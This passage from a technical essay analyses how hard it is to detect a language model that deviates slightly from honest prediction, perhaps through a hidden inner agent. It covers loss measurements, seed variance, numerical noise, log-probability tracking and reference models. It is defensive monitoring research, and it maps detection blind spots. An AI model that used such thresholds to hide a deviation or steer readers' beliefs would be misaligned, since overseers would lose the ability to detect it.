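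The general case works the same way. Write p for the true distribution, h for the honest model's and d for the deviating model's. The change in expected loss is the average of log(h/d) under p, which splits into two parts:

loss of d − loss of h = KL(h‖d) + Σ (p − h) log(h/d)

This equation is exact. The first part is e, the divergence of the deviation, and the second is a cross term that depends on how the deviation lines up with the honest model's errors.

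We can find the largest possible cross term for a small deviation. As before, d = h(1 + u). Write p = h(1 + v) in the same way, so that v is the proportional correction the honest model would need. Then:

- log(h/d) is about −u, so the cross term is about minus the average of u × v under h.
- The average of u² is about 2e.
- The average of v² is about 2g, where g is the honest model's own KL divergence from the true distribution.

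The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the average squares. Here that is √(2e × 2g), or 2√(ge). The change in loss therefore lies between about

e − 2√(ge) and e + 2√(ge)

This is a small-deviation approximation. It leaves out higher powers of u and v, and it becomes rough when either is large.

A realistic value of g is 0.1 nats per token, since Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' central estimate was that their best model was about 0.08 above the entropy floor. If e is 0.001, the cross term can reach 0.02 nats in either direction, so the loss could fall by as much as 0.019 or rise by up to 0.021. Scoring more text would measure the change more precisely, but the tester still could not work out e from it.

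The cross term matters most for small deviations because it is proportional to the shift in probabilities, while e is proportional to the square of the shift. Under the approximation, a deviation is certain to raise the loss only when e is more than 4g. If g is 0.1 nats per token, this threshold is 0.4 nats per token, close to the damage in the 2-bit copy of Llama 3 8B.

Between these extremes, if the deviation is uncorrelated with the honest model's errors, the cross term averages to zero and the loss rises by e. But in the example with g = 0.1 and e = 0.001, a correlation of just 0.05 between u and v cancels the rise.

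Training should keep the cross term small when the deviation comes from a slight change to the parameters. Training tends to make any slight change that lowers the loss, and once none is left to make, the cross term for any slight change is close to zero on text like the training text. Results for quantized copies of Llama 3 8B are fairly consistent with this. All of the copies had a higher loss than the original, and the 4-bit copy's loss rose by 0.028 nats, close to its KL divergence of 0.031.

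The argument is weaker for a model trained further to hold conversations, because it is no longer trained only to predict ordinary text. According to llama.cpp's documentation, such models usually have a higher perplexity. The argument is also weaker on text unlike the training data, where a change can lower the loss even if training would have removed it elsewhere.

ubergarm, in *Interesting comparisons!*, published measurements of 12 quantized copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model with an optional "thinking" mode. Six of the copies had nearly the same KL divergence from the original, between 0.0146 and 0.0168 nats. Their changes in loss ranged from a fall of 0.0023 to a rise of 0.0090, each with an error of about 0.0005. The copy with the lowest loss had the highest KL divergence of the six. By the approximation above, a fall of that size requires g to be at least 0.005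 nats, a fairly low bar for a real model.

Whether the loss rose or fell also depended on the text. On Wikipedia articles, five of the copies had a lower loss than the original, but only one of those five did on ubergarm's own collection of text. *All things leave behind them the Obscurity*, a longer account of the same tests, suggests that the developers may have trained the model with low-precision storage in mind. That would explain why lower precision sometimes lowered the loss, but the loss would still be a poor guide to how far each copy's predictions had moved from the original's.

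An unchanged loss is therefore weak evidence that a model is honest. A rise in loss is also ambiguous, because slightly worse training could cause the same rise in an honest model. Measuring the KL divergence between the two models avoids the cross term because it does not depend on the true distribution, but the tester needs the honest model's probabilities.

### The unknown floor

Without an honest model for comparison, a tester could try to judge the loss against an estimate of the entropy floor. The Chinchilla formula, from Hoffmann and colleagues, predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens T:

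loss = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

The last two terms shrink toward zero as the model and its training data grow, which leaves E as the estimate of the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and estimated E at 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of those results from the colors of the points in a published chart. They fitted the same formula and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. They report that Hoffmann's team confirmed its fitting procedure had stopped too early.

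The two estimates of the floor come from largely the same training runs, yet they differ by 0.12 nats, more than 100 times a deviation of 0.001 nats. Even if the newer fit is right, its standard error is 30 times the deviation. To detect the deviation, the tester would need to know the floor to within about 0.0004 nats. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, as Besiroglu and colleagues assume in a similar calculation, reaching that precision would take more than a million training runs.

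The tester could instead use the formula to predict the loss of an honest model of the same size, which does not require extrapolating all the way to the floor. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, about the size of Chinchilla, the original fit predicts a loss of 1.92 nats and the newer one predicts 1.97. The gap is still about 50 times the deviation. More training runs would reduce the error in fitting any one formula, but the floor would still depend on the choice of formula, as it does for program code. A model's absolute loss therefore cannot show whether it has deviated by 0.001 nats per token.

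## How much do honest training runs differ from one another?

Two honest runs of the same training recipe rarely end at the same loss. Training starts from random parameters and takes the text in a random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so a new seed gives a slightly different model. The spread between such models is called run-to-run variance. A tester who can't calculate what a suspect model's loss should be could train honest models of the same kind for comparison, but this variance limits what the tester can learn from them.

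### The spread in final loss

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained small models with 16 combinations of design changes and repeated each combination with a second seed. Each model used about 51.5 million parameters per token, trained on 300 million tokens of web text, and was scored on the same 10.5 million held-out tokens. Across the repeats, including five runs of one combination, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.0036 nats per token. If the variation between seeds is normally distributed and equally large for every combination, the 95% interval for that standard deviation is about 0.0027 to 0.0053.

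Before repeating the runs, Sengupta estimated the noise from the differences between the 16 combinations, using a method that assumes most design changes have no effect. The estimate was about 0.020 nats, nearly six times too high, because many of the changes did affect the loss. Extra normalization layers, for example, lowered it by 0.019 nats on average. A tester therefore needs repeated runs of exactly the same recipe, since one undocumented change could change the loss several times as much as a new seed does.

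In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured a larger spread in models with 300 million parameters, trained on 200 million tokens repeated 16 times. Over five runs, the standard deviation was 0.0082 nats when they varied both the starting parameters and the order of the data, 0.0076 when they varied only the starting parameters, and 0.0072 when they varied only the order. If the two sources were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to distinguish these figures with confidence, but the figures fit earlier findings that a small disturbance during training is enough to produce most of the spread. If so, fixing only one of the two sources would reduce the spread very little.

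Abu Ayyash (2026), in *Three-Phase Transformer*, trained a 5.5-million-parameter model on children's stories five times, changing only the starting parameters. The perplexity averaged 13.85 with a standard deviation of 0.046, which is 0.0033 nats in the loss. Abu Ayyash also compared two variants of a 123-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text. With the first random seed, one variant's final loss was 0.0064 nats lower than the other's, and it had led at all 30 evaluations. With two other seeds, its final loss was 0.008 and 0.013 nats higher. A tester who saw only the first pair of runs could have mistaken the variant with the higher loss for a deviating model, and the earlier evaluations of those two runs would have reinforced the mistake.

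| Measurement | Parameters | Runs | Standard deviation of final loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Ayyash, children's stories | 5.5 million | 5 | 0.0033 |
| Sengupta, web text | 51.5 million | 35, over 16 recipes | 0.0036 |
| Abu Ayyash, Wikipedia | 123 million | 3 of each variant | 0.005 and 0.006 |
| Kim and colleagues, web text | 300 million | 5 | 0.0082 |

*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences, but these are gaps in smoothed training loss between two runs, averaged over all of training after a warm-up period. For a 124-million-parameter model, the average gap was 0.011 nats between runs with different starting parameters and 0.016 nats between runs with different data orders. These figures probably overstate the spread in final held-out loss, because they include early training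 and because runs with different data orders train on different text at each step.

Liu and colleagues also compared runs that shared both the starting parameters and the data order. These runs had different learning rates (the size of each training step) but the same ratio of learning rate to parameter size. Across 26 comparisons, the median gap was only 0.0025 nats, so a tester who knows the original seeds could reduce the spread by reusing them. But a very close copy of the original run may reproduce the deviation too, and an exact copy certainly would.

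The spread in the table grows with model size, but the data, the number of runs and the length of training also change from row to row, so size may not be the cause. The largest of these models is less than a twentieth the size of Llama 3 8B, and Sengupta warns that the results do not establish what happens at larger scales. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained twenty models with a billion parameters each, but used them to study noise in benchmark scores. Extrapolating the spread in loss to the largest current models would be guesswork.

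### The smallest shift a tester can detect

Suppose a tester has k honest runs and compares their average loss with the loss of the model under test. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs, as distinct from s, the standard deviation between tokens. The average of the honest runs has a variance of σ²/k. The model under test is a single run, so even if it is honest, its loss has a variance of σ² around the average for the recipe. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two, σ²(1 + 1/k). For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the smallest detectable shift is therefore about

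2.5 σ √(1 + 1/k)

| Honest runs for comparison | Smallest detectable shift, σ = 0.0036 | Smallest detectable shift, σ = 0.0082 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 0.009 | 0.021 |
| Unlimited | 0.009 | 0.020 |

Extra honest runs soon stop helping because they only make the estimate of the recipe's average more precise. The tester still has just one suspect model, and its random seed may have made it better or worse than average.

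More text doesn't help much either. With s = 2.3, the noise from the choice of text falls to 0.0036 nats after about 410,000 tokens, and sooner if the tester scores all the models on the same text. After a few million tokens, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the seeds.

A floor of 0.009 nats is 45 times the deviation in the 51% example, and the best possible test could detect a deviation that large with only about 350 tokens. Still, honest runs are a better standard than the Chinchilla formula, whose two fits differ by about 0.05 nats.

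The real floor is probably higher, partly because the tester has to estimate σ, and a few runs give a poor estimate. With five honest runs and no other information about the spread, the multiplier rises from 2.5 to about 3, and with two runs to about 8.

The formula also assumes that losses follow a normal distribution, which can fail when training goes wrong, as it sometimes does. Researchers have released nine runs of the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, an open model family, each with a different seed. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) left out two of the nine because their training loss had spiked. An honest run with such a spike could look like a deviating one. These runs matter most when the tester wants very few false positives. For a false positive rate of one in a million,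 the normal curve gives a detection floor of 0.020 nats at σ = 0.0036, but nobody could train enough models to check that the curve holds that far from the average.

The comparison also works only if the other runs are honest. If the training recipe produces the same inner agent every time, all the runs' losses shift together and the difference disappears.

### Similar losses, different predictions

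Two models can have the same loss and still assign different probabilities to the next token. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 50%, and one run gives it 60% while another gives it 40%. Both runs have the same expected loss, 0.020 nats above the minimum, but the KL divergence between them is 0.081 nats, about four times either run's excess loss.

Experiments by Kim and colleagues show how large this disagreement can be in real models. They combined several runs into one predictor, an ensemble, by averaging the log-probabilities the runs gave each token and rescaling so that the probabilities summed to one. Their fitted curves put the loss at about 3.60 nats per token for a single 300-million-parameter model and 3.34 for an ensemble of unlimited size, a difference of 0.26.

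This saving is also a measure of KL divergence. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the distributions of the individual runs, and q for the ensemble's. Before rescaling, the averaged log-probabilities give a set of numbers that add up to some total Z, which is at most one. For every token x,

log q(x) = average of log pᵢ(x) − log Z

Averaging this equation over real text shows that the ensemble's loss is −log Z lower than the average loss of its members. Averaging it over tokens drawn from q shows that the mean KL divergence from the ensemble to its members is also −log Z, so the reduction in loss equals the mean divergence in every context.

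A typical run is thus about 0.26 nats per token from the consensus of many runs. If the runs' individual errors are independent and fairly small, two runs are about twice as far from each other, or roughly 0.5 nats per token. The runs' losses had a standard deviation of only 0.008, so each run makes different errors, but these add nearly the same amount to the loss every time. Repeating a small dataset 16 times may have made the runs differ more than they would have with fresh text.

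Kishino and colleagues estimated the divergence between many pairs of models, including runs with different seeds. They used 10,000 passages of about 972 bytes each and recorded the log of the probability that each model gave to each whole passage. For any two models, their method amounts to the following steps:

1. Subtract one model's log-probability from the other's for every passage.
2. Subtract the average of these differences, which removes any overall gap in loss.
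3. Square what is left, average it over the passages and divide by two.
4. Divide by the average passage length to get a figure per byte.

The third step uses the rule that, for small deviations, the log-likelihood ratio has a variance of about twice the KL divergence.

| Models compared | Bits per byte | Nats per token, at 4 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Same run, 1,000 steps apart, late in training (median) | 0.011 | 0.03 |
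| Pythia-410M, different seeds (median) | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Before and after fine-tuning (median) | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| Original and 8-bit copy (median) | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| Original and 4-bit copy (median) | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B | 1.7 | 4.7 |

The larger figures are hard to accept as divergences per token. In llama.cpp's direct measurements, the divergence of the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B was about 1/900 of the median in the table. The 4-bit copy's divergence was 23 times the 8-bit copy's, whereas the corresponding figures in the table are almost equal. Kishino and colleagues tested other models and used a different method of quantization, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The last row is also suspicious, because it implies that the smaller Pythia model would have a loss of at least 1.7 bits per byte on text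 written by the larger one, whereas Kishino and colleagues estimate the entropy of their human-written passages at about 0.71.

One possible cause is that the method works with whole passages. The variance rule holds when the text comes from one of the two models, but people wrote these passages. If one model is slightly worse at program code, for example, the per-token differences in a code passage tend to have the same sign and add up. Suppose one model is better by 0.05 nats per token on half the passages and worse by 0.05 on the other half. Over 240 tokens, the difference is 12 nats in either direction. The rule then gives half of 12 squared, or 72 nats, which is 0.3 nats per token. The true divergence could be below 0.01 nats per token if both models were about 0.1 nats above the entropy floor.

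Kishino and colleagues also found that 8-bit storage changed the scores of related models in nearly the same pattern across passages. Among eight Llama 2 models, the average similarity between these patterns was 0.98, where 1 means identical. The researchers conclude that quantization changes models in a structured way, but a difference in how the software scored the originals and the 8-bit copies could produce the same result.

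The estimate for different seeds could be too high for the same reason, though runs of one recipe should have fewer consistent strengths and weaknesses. The ensemble calculation, which does not depend on whole-passage scores, also gives a divergence of a few tenths of a nat. A tester who compares a model's probabilities with those of one other run should therefore expect a divergence hundreds of times larger than 0.001 nats per token, even if both models are honest.

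### Where honest runs agree and disagree

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the divergence directly from the models' full next-token distributions. They used five seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and 4,662 tokens of held-out text. Their example tokens have values from 0.013 to 2.87, with a middle group around 0.41. These values are listed without a unit, but 0.41 bits would be 0.28 nats, so the middle values are a few tenths of a nat whether the unit is bits or nats.

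They found that runs do not simply become more alike as training goes on. The divergence between seeds went through four phases:

- **Up to about step 16.** All the models give nearly equal probability to every token, so they differ little.
- **Steps 16 to 256.** The models learn how common each token is overall. They have nearly the same frequencies to learn, and their predictions quickly become more similar.
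- **Steps 256 to 2,000.** The models start to use context, and each does so differently. The divergence rises sharply even though every model's loss is falling.
- **After step 2,000.** The models slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest end training about as far apart as they began.

The third phase shows that loss can fall without the runs' predictions converging. The fourth suggests that seeds may matter less in larger models, although the largest model in the study had only 410 million parameters.

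The divergence also depends on the kind of token. By the end of training, the runs' predictions agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and were further apart on rare tokens than before training started. Divergence was also low on tokens that were very easy for the finished models to predict. Among harder tokens, it varied little with difficulty.

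A small deviation should therefore be easier to notice in function words and highly predictable tokens, where honest runs nearly agree, than in names, technical terms and other rare content words. But the rare words may be the most useful for influencing what readers believe or do.

### Noise in benchmark scores

A tester could also look for a deviation in benchmark scores, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, but seeds affect these scores too. Heineman and colleagues trained twenty models with a billion parameters each, varying the starting parameters in ten runs and the data order in the other ten. They compared the variation between seeds with the variation between the last few checkpoints (saved versions) of a single run.

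Benchmarks that varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds. The R² was 0.82 when the seeds changed the starting parameters and 0.86 when they changed the data order, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit. Checkpoints from one run can therefore help identify noisy benchmarks when a model is too expensive to train twice. The correlation doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are equal in size, so checkpoints cannot fully replace repeated runs.

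For models of this size, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, spanned 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of training. If those 30 scores were independent and normally distributed, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. If seeds varied by a similar amount, the formula for the smallest detectable shift would give about one percentage point, even with unlimited honest runs.

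Accuracy is also a coarse measure. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question changes only when a different option becomes the most likely. A small shift in probability usually leaves the answer the same, but can change it when two options are nearly tied. Heineman and colleagues found that measures based on the model's probabilities, such as perplexity, generally distinguished models more reliably than accuracy did. Averaging scores over several checkpoints also helped, but cannot remove differences between seeds.

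## What does comparison with a reference model add?

A tester uses a reference model as a substitute for honest prediction. The best substitute would be the same model without the deviation, and an exact earlier copy may qualify. Comparison with such a copy can reveal very small changes, but not a deviation that the copy already had. A separately trained model might lack the deviation, but it also differs from the model under test in many ways unrelated to the deviation.

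### An exact earlier copy

Suppose a tester recorded a model's probabilities for a few prompts last month and wants to know whether the model running today is the same. If the computer does the same arithmetic both times, the probabilities will match to the last digit. The tester would then know that something had changed if a single token's probability moved from 0.500000 to 0.500001.

The same model often gives slightly different probabilities when a request is repeated. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains the main reason. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101.

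A language model computes many long sums for every token, and the order in which the terms are added depends on how the program divides the work. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the program may divide the work differently for different batch sizes. The probabilities a user receives therefore depend on how busy the service is. Running the same batch again in the same way would normally give the same numbers. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, reran 25 prompts on nine setups, and every setup reproduced its own results exactly.

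The errors grow as they pass through the network. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares the values computed in two number formats across the 22 layers of a small model, TinyLlama 1.1B. The difference was more than 400 times as large after the last layer as after the first, though it never exceeded 1.3% of the values. The final difference was about 0.026 per logit (logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities). The two highest logits were 0.70 apart on average, and the most likely first token was the same in both formats for all 100 prompts.

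### How large the numerical noise is

The noise depends mainly on the number format. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16. BF16 is less precise than FP16 but covers a wider range of sizes. Wu and Xu ran a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 questions and compared the predicted distributions for the first token of each answer. The table shows the divergence between two ways of running the same weights in the same format. The last column converts that divergence into a shift in probability for a two-way choice that starts at 50%.

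| Format | Largest rounding error per number | What differed between the runs | KL divergence (nats) | Equivalent shift from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.4% | Batch size, 1 or 50 | 0.00095 | 2.2 points |
| FP16 | 0.05% | Serving program | 0.000017 | 0.3 points |
| FP32 | 0.000006% | Method of computing one step | 0.00000000007 | 0.0006 points |

*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same three values when comparing runs of a model with and without reusing stored intermediate results. BF16's rounding errors are eight times as large as FP16's, and the divergence grows with the square of the error, so BF16 should produce about 64 times the divergence. Wu and Xu measured a ratio between 50 and 70 when they compared each format with FP32.

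In BF16, a single reading cannot reliably distinguish the 51% in the two-outcome example from 50%. A tester can send the same prompt repeatedly and average the readings. If the errors are independent and centered on the same value, averaging 100 readings reduces a typical error of 2.2 points to about 0.2. Averaging does not remove the effect of new hardware or software, which can shift every reading in the same direction.

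The program that calculates the divergence can add its own errors. Yang and colleagues tested the standard function in PyTorch. It subtracts nearly equal numbers, so rounding error can exceed the true value, and the result is sometimes negative. When they compared two runs of one model, the function was wrong by about 0.0001 nats in FP16 and 0.0002 in BF16. The BF16 error is as large as the whole deviation in the 51% example. Yang and colleagues recommend calculating the divergence from the logits with a formula that avoids the subtraction, which reduced the error to less than 0.05% of the true value.

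Numerical noise affects text much more than probabilities, because one changed token alters the context for everything after it. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to write about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), changing the batch size in BF16 changed the first token that Qwen3-8B produced for 3% of prompts, and the 20th token for 28%. In FP32, the same change altered no tokens. Comparing tokens can also miss differences, since *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that probabilities drift between serving programs even where the chosen tokens are identical.

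A tester who controls the server can remove the batch noise. Thinking Machines wrote programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts then came out identical. With this kind of arithmetic, the threshold for detecting a change can be zero. In a separate speed test, the improved version of these programs took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts, compared with 26 seconds for a standard server.

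### Log-probability tracking

Customers of a commercial model do not control the server, but some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned these into a cheap test for whether a model has changed:

1. Send the single letter "x" as the prompt and request one token of output, with the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 tokens.
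2. Repeat this to collect ten responses from the earlier period and ten from the later one.
3. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest log-probability on that list.
4. Average each token's log-probability within each period, and take the absolute difference between the two averages.
5. Average these differences over all the tokens to get the test statistic.
6. Shuffle the 20 responses into two random groups of ten, recalculate the statistic, and repeat many times.

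In this permutation test, the p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the real one. If nothing has changed, the labels "earlier" and "later" are arbitrary, so the real grouping should be no more likely than a shuffled one to give a large statistic. The test needs no formula for the numerical noise, because the shuffled groups contain that noise too. Twenty responses can be split into two labeled groups of ten in 184,756 ways. Swapping the groups gives the same statistic, so the smallest possible p-value is about 1 in 92,000.

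To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and his colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five models, 290 in total. They made some by training the model further on 1 to 512 example conversations, and others by deleting some of its parameters or adding random noise to them. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that its statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

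| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 48 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 220,000 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares sampled text | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 49,000 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in average accuracy. Log-probability tracking was far better at detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's parameters, while the algebra questions required about 6% and the text comparison about 50%. It could also detect a single step of ordinary further training. All three methods had difficulty detecting training with LoRA, which makes much smaller changes to the parameters.

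The test works even though the letter "x" has nothing to do with the training conversations, because ordinary training adjusts nearly all of a model's parameters, which slightly changes its response to almost any prompt. A deviation confined to one subject might barely affect the response to "x", so a tester worried about a particular subject should include prompts about it. A provider could also recognize the test prompt and return stored probabilities for it.

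Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live services from ten providers, sending hourly requests for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services, but no provider confirmed any of them. The researchers contacted four providers. Two did not reply, and the other two would not share details, though one said it made changes regularly.

The live monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. To avoid false alarms, the researchers reported a change only when the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A statistic of 1.0 means the listed tokens' probabilities had changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, whereas a change from 50% to 51% is a factor of only 1.02. They also compared each day with the day before, so a model that changed a little every day could change a lot over time without triggering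 an alarm. Comparing each day with a fixed record from the start would avoid this problem.

### Border inputs

Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach returned log-probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin and colleagues developed a test in 2026 that uses only sampled tokens. Its prompts are border inputs, for which a model's two most likely tokens are almost tied.

The number of samples the test needs depends on temperature, a setting that many services let users change. The program divides the logits by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gap between the leading token and the others. Suppose a model gives two tokens 50% each, and a change makes them 51% and 49%. At a temperature of 0.01, the same change would move them from 50% each to 98% and 2%. The KL divergence per sample rises from 0.0002 nats to 0.6, about 3,000 times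 as much, so a few samples are enough to detect the change.

A low temperature makes a change harder to detect when one token already leads clearly, because the model returns that token every time, both before and after the change, and the tester learns nothing. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio goes to zero when one token leads and, for almost any change in the parameters, to infinity when two or more tie for the lead.

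Limited precision makes exact ties fairly common. BF16 stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of one eighth, so two logits of about 20 can become equal through rounding alone. Numerical noise can also make a near-tie resolve differently from one request to the next. To find border inputs, the researchers sent many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial services.

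The border-input method records 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later compares them with three new answers to each input. On an expanded set of altered models, it achieved an AUC of 0.90 with hourly testing that costs $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only sampled text achieved 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. When the change to detect was a single step of further training, the border-input method achieved an AUC of 0.87.

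In a separate trial, the researchers monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One is directly confirmed by the provider's public log, which shows that it replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different model of 14 billion parameters. That change is far larger than the deviations considered here.

Low temperature removes most of the sampling noise, but it amplifies numerical noise as much as a real change. In BF16, numerical noise is typically larger than a shift from 50% to 51%, so a tester looking for a shift that small would again have to average over many requests or many border inputs.

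### Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025

Developers can miss changes even when they have the original model and full access to the server. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September of that year:

- From August 5, the system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour on August 31, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic.
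- From August 25, a faulty setting occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- Code released at about the same time triggered an error in a step that selects the most likely tokens. The program sometimes dropped the most likely token altogether.

Users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from ordinary variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late that month. It fixed the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the correction on September 18. Its benchmarks had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also said that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in question.

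A comparison of probabilities could have been far more sensitive than a benchmark, but only on requests that the bug affected. If the system had routed each request independently and sent 0.8% to the wrong servers, ten test requests would have had an 8% chance of including a misrouted one, and a 90% chance would have required 287 requests. But the routing tended to keep a user on the same server, so a tester could have sent many requests from one account without ever reaching the wrong ones. Log-probability tracking might also have missed the third bug, which affected the selection of tokens, because a service that calculates its reported log-probabilities before that step would have returned normal values.

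### When the earlier copy already deviates

None of Anthropic's three bugs involved a model's goals, but a sufficiently sensitive test would have flagged all of them. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to distinguish between possible causes of a change, such as further training, new hardware or a different hidden instruction to the model. An alarm is a reason to investigate, but most alarms will have ordinary explanations because providers update their systems often.

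Finding no change is equally limited as evidence of honesty. If an inner agent formed during training, every copy of the finished model contains it, so today's probabilities will match last month's perfectly.

A developer could instead compare the model with an earlier version, saved during training before the inner agent formed. But ordinary learning after that point would also make the two versions differ. Kishino and colleagues estimated a difference of about 0.03 nats per token between versions 1,000 steps apart late in training, which is 30 times a deviation of 0.001. The developer would also have to guess when the deviation began.

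### A separately trained reference

A model from a separate training run may not share the deviation, but even runs without the deviation are around 0.3 nats per token apart when their seeds differ. Suppose that the reference is this far from the model that the tested run would have produced without the deviation, and that the deviation is 0.001 nats.

By the 3.1/e rule, the best possible test could distinguish the honest version's text from the reference's after about ten tokens. A tester who treated any difference from the reference as a deviation would therefore flag every honest model almost immediately.

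Raising the threshold to 0.3 nats does not solve the problem. The deviation can move the model toward the reference or away from it, and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument used for held-out loss gives the possible range. With a reference error of g, the measured divergence lies between about

g + e − 2√(ge) and g + e + 2√(ge)

For g = 0.3 and e = 0.001, a deviating model's divergence from the reference can range from 0.27 to 0.34 nats. An honest model's divergence would be 0.30, so a deviating model can look closer to the reference than an honest one. A deviation unrelated to the reference's errors adds only 0.001 nats. To detect that increase, the tester would have to know the honest divergence to within a fraction of 1%, but it varies from one pair of runs to another.

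### When the tester knows the direction

A separately trained reference is more useful if the tester knows what kind of deviation to look for. Suppose they suspect that a model favors one company's products. They collect contexts in which the next token will name either that company or a competitor. In each context they calculate the company's log-odds, which is the log of the ratio of its probability to the competitor's. They subtract the reference's log-odds from the model's and average the differences over the contexts.

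In a two-way choice near 50%, a log-odds shift of L produces a KL divergence of about L²/8. The deviation of 0.001 nats therefore corresponds to a shift of about 0.09 in favor of the company in every context. A reference error of 0.3 nats corresponds to a shift of about 1.5, but it favors the company in some contexts and the competitor in others. If the errors are independent, averaging over m contexts reduces their combined effect to about 1.5/√m, while the deviation stays at 0.09. The two are equal when m is about 300.

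The same reasoning applies to any direction, meaning a fixed pattern of which tokens gain probability and which lose it in each context. If the reference's error is spread evenly over m independent directions, each direction has a share of 0.3/m nats. The tester measures only the direction of the suspected deviation, so only that direction's share interferes with the measurement. That share must be well below e, so m must be far above 0.3/e.

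For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, m must be about 6.2 times as large, the same factor as in the formula for held-out loss.

| Deviation (nats per token) | m at which the reference error equals the deviation | m for 5% false positives and 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 190 |
| 0.001 | 300 | 1,900 |
| 0.0002 | 1,500 | 9,300 |
| 0.0001 | 3,000 | 19,000 |

This argument is a heuristic and hasn't been proved for real models. Language models have millions or billions of parameters and can respond to an enormous number of contexts, so thousands of independent directions are possible. But the errors may not be spread evenly over them. If just 1% of the reference's error lay in the direction that the tester measures, that portion would be 0.003 nats, three times the deviation.

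Errors in related contexts are probably correlated. One honest run might produce slightly more favorable predictions about the company than another because certain articles appeared at a different point in its training. That difference would favor the company in nearly every context, just as the deviation would. If the errors in any two contexts have a correlation of r, then m cannot exceed 1/r, however many contexts the tester collects. Reaching an m of 1,900 requires a correlation below about 0.0005. The heuristic may be least reliable for broad preferences of this kind, which are among the deviations a tester would most want to detect.

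### Several references and weaker ones

Extra reference runs reduce the error only a little, as in the comparison of losses. If the runs' errors are independent, averaging the log-probabilities of k references leaves an error of about 0.15 × (1 + 1/k) nats. The error is 0.18 nats with five references and can't fall below 0.15, so extra references can at most halve the required m.

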